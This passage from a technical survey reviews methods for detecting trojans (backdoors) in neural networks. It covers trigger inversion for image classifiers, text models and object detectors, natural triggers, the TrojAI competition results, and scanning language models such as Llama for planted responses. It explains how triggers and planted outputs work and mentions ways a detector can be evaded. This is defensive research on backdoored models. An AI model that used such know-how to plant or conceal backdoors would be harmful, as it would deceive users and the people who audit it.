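|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

is roughly a number of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is on the small side.

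Suppose that a digit classifier needs masks of size 60, 62, 65, 66, 70, 71, 74, 75 and 80 for nine labels and 12 for the tenth. The median is 68. The distances from it, from smallest to largest, are 2, 2, 3, 3, 6, 6, 7, 8, 12 and 56, so the MAD is 6. The tenth label has an index of 56/(1.4826 × 6) = 6.3 and is the suspected target. The label with the mask of 80 has an index of only 1.3, and a mask larger than the median would not be suspicious anyway.

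The rule handles a second trojan better than the Q-test on the final layer. If the mask of 60 shrank to 14, the median and the MAD would stay the same, and the two small masks would have indices of 6.3 and 6.1. But like the Q-test, the rule does not work for a network with two classes, because both masks are equally far from the median and the index is always 1/1.4826 = 0.67.

With a threshold of 2, false alarms also become more likely as the number of labels grows. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. A clean network with ten labels would then have about a one in five chance of raising an alarm.

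Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks, four with a white square over about 1% of the image and two made with TrojanNN, the attack that designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons. Each trojaned network had a label with an index above 3, and none of the six matching clean networks had one above 2. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the rule flagged 23 labels besides the true target. Wang and colleagues regard these labels as unusually vulnerable, but a normal distribution would produce about 29 such labels by chance.

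For that face recogniser, the search took 14.6 seconds per label on average, and 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels on one graphics processor. For the TrojanNN networks, which have 2,622 labels, a full search could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore stop every search after a few steps, rank the labels by mask size, and finish the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random, which they use to estimate normal mask sizes. This cut the face recogniser's search time from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

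### Why there is a small pattern to find

The search often succeeds, even though it covers tens of thousands of pixels, because attackers usually train on both the original images and their stamped copies. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, argue that training on such pairs makes the trigger a strong feature of the target class, since the trigger is the only difference between the two images. The feature also has to outweigh every other feature in an image, because the attacker wants the trigger to work on all images.

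Liu and colleagues picture the result as a landscape whose height is the network's score for the target. In a clean network, the images of one class form a hill in one region. A trojan adds a sharp ridge across the whole landscape, so a search that starts from any image can run into it.

According to *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), existing attacks produce trojans that respond to many variations of the trigger, so the network's output changes slowly around a triggered input, and gradient descent can find the trigger from many starting points and with many step sizes.

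A search can therefore succeed without finding the attacker's pattern. In one of the TrojanNN face recognisers, the planted trigger was a square with a mask size of 3,481. Neural Cleanse returned a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image, and it still set off the trojan. This helps detection, because the defender needs to find only one working pattern.

### Starting from a single neuron

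Optimisation can find a pattern that produces the target label but isn't the trojan's trigger. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle in an image classifier as the trigger for "airplane" and ran Neural Cleanse on that label repeatedly. In about 60% of runs the search ended near the rectangle. In the other 40% it ended at something like an aircraft's wing, which also causes a network to classify an image as an airplane. The result depended only on the search's random starting values. A wing pattern may be no smaller than the patterns for other labels, in which case Neural Cleanse would not flag the network.

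ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) uses the network's inner neurons to decide where to search for a trigger. It runs the network on a clean image and holds all but one of the neurons in a layer at their observed values. It then varies the remaining neuron's activation and records how each label's score changes. In an example from the paper, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the score for "car" is 0.1. When the activation reaches 70, the score jumps to 1.2 and the network classifies the image as "car".

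In a ReLU network, the curve relating the neuron's activation to a label's score consists of straight segments. Finding every bend exactly can take exponentially many steps in the number of layers, so ABS samples the curve and takes extra samples wherever three neighbouring points do not lie on a line.

ABS then ranks the neurons. Suppose a neuron can raise the "airplane" score by 9, 11 and 8 on three images, and the "car" score by 2, 7 and 1. ABS keeps the smallest rise for each label, 8 and 1, because a trojan should work on every image. It ranks the neuron by the difference between the two largest of these values, here 7, because a neuron for an ordinary feature often raises several related labels together.

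For each of the ten top-ranked neurons, ABS searches for a small pattern that excites the neuron while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. This is rarely possible for a neuron used in ordinary recognition, because its neighbours respond to the same parts of the image. ABS then stamps the pattern on images not used in the search and scores the network by the share of them that change to the target label.

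Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, using one image per label. In nearly all the trojaned groups, the recovered patterns changed the classification of at least 90% of the images. The best patterns for clean networks usually had much lower success rates, but the rate reached 80% for two CIFAR-10 architectures. Some of these clean networks classified any image with an antler-like shape on it as a deer.

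ABS's reported advantage over Neural Cleanse is probably overstated. On four CIFAR-10 architectures with triggers in the pixels, Liu and colleagues report detection rates for Neural Cleanse of 7% to 27% with one image per label and 60% to 73% with the whole training set, compared with 98% to 100% for ABS. But the paper's detection rates for ABS are actually the average success rates of the patterns it recovered. The triggers also covered about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse was already starting to fail. ABS's speed advantage is clearer, since it scanned a face recogniser with 2,622 labels in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

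ABS depends on one neuron being enough to set off the trojan, and on that neuron ranking near the top. In one network from TrojAI's first round, the neuron that carried the trojan ranked 134th, so a search from the top ten missed it.

### Choosing which label to search

The attacker can also limit the trojan to one class of input, so that only a stamped 3 becomes a 7. Neural Cleanse then has to search every pair of a source class and a target class. A network with *N* classes needs *N*(*N* − 1) of these searches, plus *N* searches for trojans that work on all classes, for a total of *N*². Some networks in TrojAI's second round have 23 classes and so need 529 searches, which Neural Cleanse could not finish in 15 hours.

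Stopping most searches early, as in the shortcut for large networks, risks dropping the right one. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the true target had the smallest mask after the first few rounds in only 60% to 70% of a sample of trojaned TrojAI networks. The paper's method, K-Arm, leaves every search open and keeps choosing which one to continue. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

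K-Arm first gives each search two short rounds. After that it continues a randomly chosen search 30% of the time, and otherwise the one with the highest value of

(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size.

The formula favours searches whose masks have shrunk quickly or are already small. The paper prints the first difference the other way round, which would favour the searches with the least progress and contradicts its own explanation. With β at 100,000, a mask of size 1,000 adds 100 to the value and a mask of size 250 adds 400, so small masks count for more as the search goes on. The random choices give searches that progress slowly at first another chance. Finally, K-Arm compares the size of the smallest mask with a fixed threshold, 300 for TrojAI networks, instead of applying an outlier rule.

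A screening step removes most of the searches before they start. It keeps a pair of source and target classes only if the target's score is in the top quarter of all labels on at least 90% of the source class's clean images. Like the test on the final layer's weights, this works because training on stamped images makes the network slightly associate the features of other classes with the target. On ImageNet classifiers, screening cut 1,000 possible targets to 20.

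Shen and colleagues compared the methods on the labelled networks of the first four TrojAI rounds, leaving out those with colour filters. The table gives the share of networks that each method classified correctly and the average time per network.

| Round | Neural Cleanse | ABS | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72%, 624 s | 67%, 543 s | 90%, 276 s |
| 2 | over 30,000 s | 62%, 1,527 s | 89%, 341 s |
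| 3 | over 30,000 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 91%, 291 s |
| 4 | over 30,000 s | 79%, 525 s | 89%, 204 s |

In rounds 2 to 4, K-Arm took 61% to 80% less time than ABS and about 99% less than Neural Cleanse. In round 1, where each network has only five classes, it took about half as long. Most of the speed comes from screening, which in round 2 cut the time from 1,957 to 141 seconds and lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. A check for false alarms then raised accuracy to 89%. It also searches for a pattern in the opposite direction, from target to source, and discounts the pair if both patterns are small.

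### Triggers that are not patches

No single mask and pattern can describe a colour filter, because the filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the image. The same problem arises with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. ABS can handle simple filters by searching for a transformation of the pixels and their local averages, but it can't handle more complicated changes.

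In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) moved part of the search from the pixels to the features that the network computes. They looked at the last convolutional layer of trojaned networks and found that triggered images had nearly the same values in a small group of neurons, even when their pixels were very different. The other neurons still varied with the content of the image. The features of triggered images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface on which some coordinates are fixed and the rest are free.

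Their method, FeatureRE, looks for a mask over the neurons and, at the same time, for a transformation of the image that puts those neurons at a fixed value. A small neural network plays the part of the transformation. In each step FeatureRE does the following:

1. It transforms some clean images and averages the values of the masked neurons.
2. It writes these averages into the features of untransformed images and leaves the other neurons alone.
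3. It runs the rest of the network and adjusts the transformation and the mask so that the output moves towards the target.

Three limits keep the search from finding an arbitrary distortion. The transformed image has to stay close to the original, the masked neurons have to take similar values on different images, and the mask can cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a trojan if the reconstructed trigger makes the model classify more than 80% of images as the target class.

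The following table gives detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks per trigger type and ten clean images per class.

| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| Warping | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| A different pattern for each image | 58% | 55% | 95% |

On patches, the three methods differ by at most two networks out of 40. On filters, K-Arm missed all 20 trojaned networks, which is unsurprising, since Shen and colleagues designed it for small triggers. FeatureRE's average over these networks and two smaller sets was 93%. The sets are so small that a few networks would move a score by several points, but the gap in the last row is far too large to be explained that way.

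UNICORN, a later method from the same group, treats every trigger as a patch in a suitable space. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write the triggered image as

*x*′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*)φ(*x*) + *m*Δ),

where φ converts the image to another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With other choices of φ, it covers colour filters, warping, and triggers that reduce the number of colours in an image. The defender does not know the right φ, so UNICORN trains one small network to stand in for φ and another for φ⁻¹, alongside the mask and the pattern.

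Two networks with that much freedom could change almost any image into one classified as the target, without activating a trojan. UNICORN therefore adds a condition based on the same observation as FeatureRE. It takes about a tenth of the features from a stamped image and the rest from a different image, and requires the network being tested to still classify the combination as the target. Ordinary features of the target class should fail this test more often than trojan features, because the second image's features compete with them.

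UNICORN's recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight attacks. This measures how well the triggers work in networks known to have a trojan. FeatureRE's 93% is a different measure that also counts clean networks, so comparing the two figures does not show which method detects more trojans.

### Triggers made of words

Gradient descent works by making small changes, so it can't adjust a word directly the way it can adjust the brightness of a pixel. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each. BERT, a common language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers, too many to try them all.

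PICCOLO, a method by the TrojAI team led by Purdue University, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary. It rewrites the splitting and lookup steps as matrix multiplications, so a mixture of words can pass through the model and gradients can flow back to the probabilities. When one probability is 1 and the others are 0, the rewritten model gives the same output as the original.

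The search often finds only some of the words in a trigger, and one word alone may have a low attack success rate. PICCOLO therefore tests whether the model's decision depends unusually strongly on the presence of any of the most likely words, rather than relying on attack success rate. Its AUROC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, and it put the team first in rounds 6 and 7 of TrojAI.

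However, an attacker cannot type a mixture of words, and the best mixture may not be close to any real word. DBS, from the same team, deals with this through the softmax function, which turns each token's score *v*ᵢ into a weight proportional to e^(*v*ᵢ/τ). The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights spread. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 5 gives weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. A temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993, 0.007 and almost zero, which is practically a single token.

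DBS starts with a smoother problem, then lowers and adjusts the temperature as the search proceeds. A low temperature from the start would produce real tokens, but the loss would change so abruptly that the search would get stuck on the wrong ones. The true trigger stays a good solution at every temperature, so the search can gradually close in on it. On 1,584 models from rounds 6 to 8 and 120 from other attacks, DBS was up to 43 percentage points more accurate than the four methods it was compared with. Using the triggers it found to train the trojans out of models reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

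### Object detectors

An object detector proposes many boxes in an image and gives each a class and a confidence. The defender has to consider which object the trojan affects, what it turns the object into, which boxes will change, and where the trigger has to be. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 50 hours per model on TrojAI's round 10, where the limit was ten minutes.

ODSCAN, also from the Purdue team, first picks a few likely pairs of source and target class. For each pair, it optimises a patch against all boxes at once for a few steps, then continues with only the boxes whose confidence in the target class has risen most, updating the selection as it goes. This reduced the time to a few hundred seconds.

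The trojans in these rounds responded only to patches close to the planted one, so the shape of the patch mattered. ODSCAN represents its mask as a polygon whose corners gradient descent can move, which keeps the search from spreading over the image. But many of its recovered triggers worked on only 50% to 70% of images, and adversarial patches on clean models can also exceed 50%. To tell triggers from adversarial patches, ODSCAN uses both the confidence of the changed boxes and the number of images affected. On 594 models it had an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification.

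In round 13, where the test models differed from the training models, ODSCAN had the highest AUROC, 0.93, compared with 0.52 for the linear weight classifier. ODSCAN searches each model for a trigger, so it depends less on the test models resembling the labelled training models. But its use of a polygon also relies on knowledge of the benchmark, since TrojAI's patches were polygons.

### Results across the TrojAI rounds

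Three TrojAI teams used inversion in many rounds: Purdue and its partners, Indiana University Bloomington, and SRI International. The table gives AUROC and cross-entropy for the rounds on images and on language tasks other than free text generation.

| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 0.91 / 0.30 | | |
| 2 | Image classification | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.71 / 6.19 | 0.88 / 0.47 |
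| 3 | Image classification | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 1.54 | 0.91 / 0.37 |
| 4 | Image classification | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 1.35 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.31 | |
| 6 | Sentiment | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.79 | |
| 7 | Named entities | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.51 | |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.92 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.60 | |
| 9 | Several language tasks | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.48 |
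| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 / 0.17 | | |
| 11 | Image classification | | | 0.86 / 0.48 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.93 / 0.28 | | |

Purdue's AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 over eleven rounds, and its cross-entropy was always below 0.3465, the pass mark of the first round. The other columns show that results depend heavily on the detector. In round 4, three teams searched for triggers in the same networks and scored 0.90, 0.61 and 0.93. Indiana's cross-entropy reached 6.19 in round 2 because its detector gave confident wrong answers for many networks, although it still ranked them better than chance.

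Inversion did well where weight classifiers lacked suitable training data. In round 9, Purdue's inversion scored 0.92, while the linear weight classifier averaged 0.77 even with additional models. In round 11, with plenty of similar image classifiers, the linear method scored 0.99 and SRI's inversion scored 0.86.

TrojAI counts inversion results in 17 rounds, but some of the other five rounds do not involve a reconstructed trigger. In the reinforcement-learning rounds, SRI reached 1.00 with a detector that classifies an agent by how sensitive its outputs are to each part of its view. In the language-model round, Purdue also reached 1.00 by searching for the planted response instead of the trigger.

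The good scores took a lot of computing time. K-Arm needed 201 seconds per network on the round 4 test server, or about 16 hours for all 288 networks. In later rounds, the ICSI team's weight statistics often classified a whole test set in ten minutes. Inversion is easily fast enough for a buyer with one model to check, but the operator of a public library with thousands of models may have to reserve it for those that a faster test has flagged.

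### What the defender has to guess

An inversion method relies on an assumption about the trigger. In Neural Cleanse, the assumption is that the trigger is small. Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected every trojan in one type of CIFAR-10 network when the trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none above that. A faint pattern over the whole image can also count as large. Blended at α = 0.1 over a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, it has a mask size of 78, which would not stand out among the masks of 60 to 80 in the worked example. To detect the trojan, the search would have to find a more compact pattern that also sets it off. FeatureRE and UNICORN relax the assumption, but both still require a small mask among the features or in the transformed image.

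The same trigger pattern or transformation also has to work on all the images in the search. If a trojan affects only stamped 3s, a search that averages over all ten digits may miss it, which is why K-Arm has to consider pairs of classes. Some trojans in models that answer questions about images need both a patch in the image and a word in the question, so a search for either one alone gets no signal. SRI's TIJO optimises the two together and raised the AUROC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

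Finally, the defender has to specify a target in the loss. A digit classifier has only ten possible targets, so the defender can try them all. An object detector may label a person as a traffic cone or omit the person's bounding box, and each kind of effect needs its own loss. The defender can find only the kinds that someone has thought to write a loss for. If the model generates text, the target may be any sentence, so there is no list of labels to try.

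## Triggers that nobody planted

A trigger search can also succeed on a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 normally trained models and found at least one working trigger in each, 315 in total. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the image, made one ImageNet classifier assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. Triggers found in clean models are called natural trojans, and they are false alarms for a buyer who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model.

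### Where natural triggers come from

Some natural triggers resemble distinctive features of the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, found a 25 by 25 pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird images as juncos. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak. The network had correctly learned that such a beak indicates a junco, but it gave the beak more weight than the rest of the bird. Another clean network, from TrojAI's second round, had two classes of blue octagonal sign that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS found a patch resembling the target class's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported a trojan.

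Other natural triggers come from spurious correlations, features that accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. TrojAI's testers give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that associates football pitches with schools. Someone could disguise a military base as a school by building a pitch there. Tao and colleagues studied a sentiment classifier whose output changed from positive to negative on 90% of test reviews when they added the word "tomatoes". In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also linked natural triggers in models of program code to dataset bias, and found them weaker than planted ones.

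Optimisation can also produce adversarial patches, which need not resemble anything. In another clean TrojAI network, two classes of sign had nearly the same symbol, and ABS found a patch that made the network classify one as the other without clearly containing features of either. Triggers can also take forms other than patches. Tao and colleagues found faint ripples, mostly in the fine detail of the image, that made 20 clean models assign an average of 89% of images to a chosen class.

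A defender can avoid many natural triggers by searching only for very small patterns, but will then miss larger planted ones. The planted polygons in TrojAI's second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS searched for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

### Comparing the trigger with the class

If a trigger works because it contains pieces of the target class, it should change the internal features that distinguish the two classes. A planted trigger should mostly change other features. Ex-Ray uses this difference to check triggers that another scanner has found.

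It begins with ordinary images of the source and target classes. It splits the network at a late layer, so that *g* turns an image into features and *h* turns the features into a class. It then searches for the smallest mask *M*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, for which exchanging the masked features also exchanges the classes:

*h*(*M* · *g*(target image) + (1 − *M*) · *g*(source image)) = target

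*h*(*M* · *g*(source image) + (1 − *M*) · *g*(target image)) = source

Ex-Ray then repeats the search, replacing the target images with source images that carry the candidate trigger. Both conditions are necessary because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the source class as well as by adding features of the target. In one clean network, masks that had to satisfy only the first condition had only one feature in common, even though the trigger was natural.

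Ex-Ray compares the two masks by taking the smaller of their values at each feature, adding these up, and dividing by the smaller of the two masks' totals. Suppose a layer has five features and the mask separating the classes is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0). A trigger with the mask (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0.2, 0) has an overlap of 1.5/1.7, or 88%, and is probably natural. A trigger with the mask (0, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.9) has an overlap of 0.1/1.8, or 6%, and is probably planted. Because the search for masks is imprecise, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other on more than 80% of the images. It reports a model as clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

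The table shows the effect on ABS for TrojAI's labelled networks.

| Round and trigger | False alarms, ABS alone | False alarms with Ex-Ray | Trojans found, ABS alone | Trojans found with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| 2, filter | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| 3, polygon | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| 3, filter | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
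| 4, polygon | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| 4, filter | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |

Ex-Ray removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms, but it also rejected 15% to 30% of the trojans that ABS had found. The team had accepted many false alarms from ABS by letting it search for large triggers, so that it would miss few trojans. On the round 4 polygons, Ex-Ray raised the accuracy from 0.44 with ABS alone to 0.86, while calling every network clean would have scored 0.78. After tuning on the labelled networks, the team also submitted ABS with and without Ex-Ray to the leaderboard. Ex-Ray raised the AUROC on hidden test networks from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

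The gain for Neural Cleanse was less useful. On the round 2 polygons, false alarms fell from 332 to 73, but the number of trojans found also fell, from 180 to 127. Accuracy rose from 0.483 to 0.732, which is only slightly higher than the accuracy of calling every network clean.

Ex-Ray sometimes keeps false alarms and sometimes misses planted triggers. It kept the false alarm for the two nearly identical signs because the adversarial patch did not use the features that separate them. It also classified a planted red polygon as natural in a trojaned network whose source and target signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border. An attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose, or train the network so that triggered images produce the same internal features as the target class. When Liu and colleagues tried this second attack, the combined detector still detected the trojaned network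 at every strength that left the network usable, but its false alarms on 20 clean networks rose from none to 65%. The strongest version also reduced the trojaned network's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.82.

### Removing class features from the search

Ex-Ray checks a trigger after the search has finished. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) instead keeps the search away from class features from the start. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier in which each clean class's row of weights is a weighted sum of that class's training examples. An input orthogonal to all those examples then scores zero for the class. For a trojan's target class, the sum also includes triggered images of other classes, so some inputs orthogonal to the target's own examples still score above zero.

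A deep network does not satisfy these assumptions exactly. For each class, the method uses a few clean images to learn which late-layer features identify it, and penalises candidate triggers whose features resemble them. Yang and colleagues added the penalty to several detectors, including MMBD, which searches for an input that raises one class's score as far as possible above all the others. The table shows how often the detectors correctly identified clean models as clean, from ten models per dataset with five runs each.

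| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 52% | 46% | not run |
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 62% | 10% |
| Neural Cleanse with penalty | 70% | 74% | 28% |
| MMBD | 86% | 76% | 78% |
| MMBD with penalty | 96% | 86% | 88% |

UNICORN wrongly flagged about half of the clean models it was run on, and Neural Cleanse flagged 90% of the clean TinyImageNet models. Many of the Neural Cleanse flags may be due to chance rather than class features, because its outlier rule would flag about 60% of clean models with 40 classes if mask sizes were independent and normally distributed. Chance would also explain why the penalty helped so little on TinyImageNet. Each dataset had only ten clean models, so a single model could account for a ten-point difference.

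### The TrojAI studies

To find clean models that might contain unplanted triggers, TrojAI's testers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL) examined each team's best entry in the first twelve rounds. They looked for clean test models that at most half of the teams had classified correctly, and found 126 among 1,730, or about 7%. The share was 14% in round 5, while rounds 2, 11 and 12 had only one or two candidates each.

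The second round had only two candidates, although ABS had raised false alarms on about 40% of that round's clean training networks. The count used each team's best entry, and teams had by then tuned their detectors to avoid such errors, so a clean model can contain a natural trigger without becoming a candidate.

The group then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random sets of clean models from the same round. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, with most of the six candidates trained at the highest setting. In round 5, the candidates again tended to have stronger adversarial training, and half had been trained on the same one of the eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews.

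This link is suggestive at best. The group tested many settings at a 95% threshold, so about one in twenty would stand out by chance, and the pattern did not appear in every round. Many strongly hardened clean models caused no trouble. The link also seems to conflict with the purpose of hardening, which was to suppress natural triggers. ABS did raise fewer false alarms in round 3, when hardening began, than in round 2. Hardening may remove some natural triggers and still make a model unlike the less hardened ones that detectors were mostly tuned on, but the study did not test this.

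The testers optimised patches against the round 11 image classifiers to find out whether clean models contain triggers like the planted ones. They used three patch sizes, placed the patches either in a corner of the background or on the traffic sign, and repeated each attack with five random starts. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted polygons did.

Large background patches worked on most images, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked on fewer than 20% of images. Small patches placed on the sign almost never worked on more than 10% when they contained random noise or pieces of an unfamiliar sign, so the effect depended on the optimised content and not just on covering part of the sign.

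Success rates were similar for clean and trojaned models, except that a group of small patches on the sign had very high success rates only in trojaned models. Many of these patches were rediscoveries of the trojan. When the testers attacked a class that the trojan also affected, 73% of the patches with success rates above 80% made the model predict the trojan's target class. Once the testers removed patches that shared a source or target with the trojan, the difference disappeared. They concluded that natural vulnerabilities were weaker than planted triggers, which worked almost every time, and that these vulnerabilities did not seem to be distorting the programme's scores.

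An earlier comparison in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) supports this. The best of four alternative triggers reached a 100% success rate on each of eight trojaned TrojAI classifiers, while two clean classifiers classified more than half of the patched images correctly.

However, round 11 was a poor place to look for the cause of false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean test models was a candidate. The study could not show whether the models that most detectors got wrong in other rounds had stronger natural triggers. Its result also depends on the testers' requirement that the patch work under simulated rain, fog and other changes. Tao and colleagues set no such requirement when they examined 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. Natural patches succeeded on 76% to 96% of images in those models, so a high success rate alone does not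 prove that someone planted a trojan.

### A vulnerability or an insertion

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by four conditions: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, a fixed transformation of those inputs makes it predict a target class, the transformation works on most inputs of the attacked class, and a person would still classify the transformed inputs as before. None of these conditions depends on who caused the vulnerability. Trigger inversion tests roughly the same conditions, so it can find a vulnerability but cannot show that someone inserted it.

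Distinguishing planted triggers from natural ones requires outside knowledge, such as where an attacker would put a trigger. *TABOR* (2019), an early study of trigger reconstruction, describes a recovered pattern that covered the traffic sign itself. The experimenters had assumed a planted trigger would be in a corner, so they counted the pattern as a naturally existing trojan.

A weight classifier has the opposite limitation, because it detects differences in how models were trained whether or not they produce a working trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tests a method on small language models with a synthetic trojan. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the network's response to each token, compared with clean fine-tunes, and flags a model if any token stands out. It flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter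 of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

In the other example, retraining some layers on clean data to hide a trojan had destroyed it, but the method still ranked a piece of the trigger phrase first among about 152,000 tokens. Khilar also reset all the weights that the method reads in a model with a working trojan, and the attack success rate remained at 97%. The method was therefore detecting a trace of the insertion, and the other weights were enough to run the trojan.

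Inversion and weight analysis should disagree on cases like these. Inversion searches for a working trigger, so it should miss the destroyed trojan but flag the untampered ImageNet classifier with the 22-pixel patch. Khilar did not run an inversion method on the same models, so the claim about the destroyed trojan is a prediction. Which detector is right depends on whether the buyer is investigating a supplier, in which case a destroyed trojan still matters, or is concerned that users could exploit a natural trigger.

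Neither detector measures intent. Some models in TrojAI's sentiment round of March 2021 were contaminated by accident. A detector that flagged them would have been right that they were vulnerable and that their training had made them so, even though nobody had meant to attack them.

A buyer who has found a trigger can get some further evidence of whether it was planted by trying it on an independently trained model. Tao and colleagues built natural triggers that worked on three classifiers at once, and most of these triggers also succeeded on more than 70% of images when tried on other architectures trained on the same data. A planted trigger should usually fail on a model that the attacker did not tamper with. But natural triggers built on a single model may transfer less well, and a planted trigger will work on both models if the attacker poisoned a public dataset that both used.

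## Scanning language models for planted responses

A trojan in a language model can produce any text the attacker chose, such as a link, a slogan or a command that deletes a database. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10³¹ different targets of seven tokens, far too many to try. The trigger is also an unknown string, so most recent scanners avoid searching for the trigger and target together. They look for the planted response, for training text that the model has memorised, or for traces of fine-tuning in the weights.

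### Why a joint search fails

In principle, a defender could search for the trigger and the target together. The search adjusts a trial trigger until the model gives the same next token after every prompt, adds that token to the suspected target, and moves to the next one. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in which they had planted a trojan. They used four optimisers, including DBS, which had worked well on text classifiers. With all four, the loss kept jumping, especially when the search moved to a new token, and the search did not recover the trigger and target.

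The trigger has to consist of real tokens, work on every prompt, and produce all the target's tokens in the right order. A single wrong token changes everything the model writes after it.

A search can also return words that make the target response more likely even in a model without a trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the answer "positive". The paper's method excludes such words from the search.

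### BAIT: finding the target from its first token

BAIT, from the TrojAI team led by Purdue University, searches only for the target. It relies on the fact that language models generate each token based on the prompt and the answer so far. During the attacker's training, the model sees the same target sentence after many different prompts. It needs the trigger to start the sentence, but can then largely predict each token of the target from the previous one. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if someone supplies the target's first token after ordinary prompts without the trigger, a trojaned model will give the rest of the target a high average probability.

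The defender does not know the first token either, but can try the whole vocabulary:

1. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same token to each as the start of the answer.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and keeps the few tokens with the highest averages.
3. It adds each of these tokens to the answer and repeats the step. It drops sequences with high entropy, which means that the model has no clear favourite for the next token.
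4. It does this for every possible first token and scores the model by the sequence that follows most consistently. A score above 0.9 counts as a trojan.

Suppose the planted target is "Click" followed by a malicious link. A clean model might follow "Click" with an invitation to explore when the prompt is about national parks, and with a recipe when the prompt asks for a children's meal. A trojaned model would output the link in both cases. If it gave the link probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97 after three prompts, the average would be 0.94. In the clean model, the most likely next word changes with the prompt, so no single word would have a high average probability.

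Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed a similar regularity, which they call sequence lock: trojaned models generate the target with unusually high and steady confidence.

BAIT needs a model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can scan a model through an online service that returns those probabilities. Reese and colleagues report a test on 125 models, about half of them trojaned. Twelve came from TrojAI's round 19, and the Purdue team fine-tuned another 110 from Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI models that the team trojaned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The triggers were words or phrases, often in pairs that had to occur together, and the targets were fixed strings, mostly sentences of 5 to 20 words.

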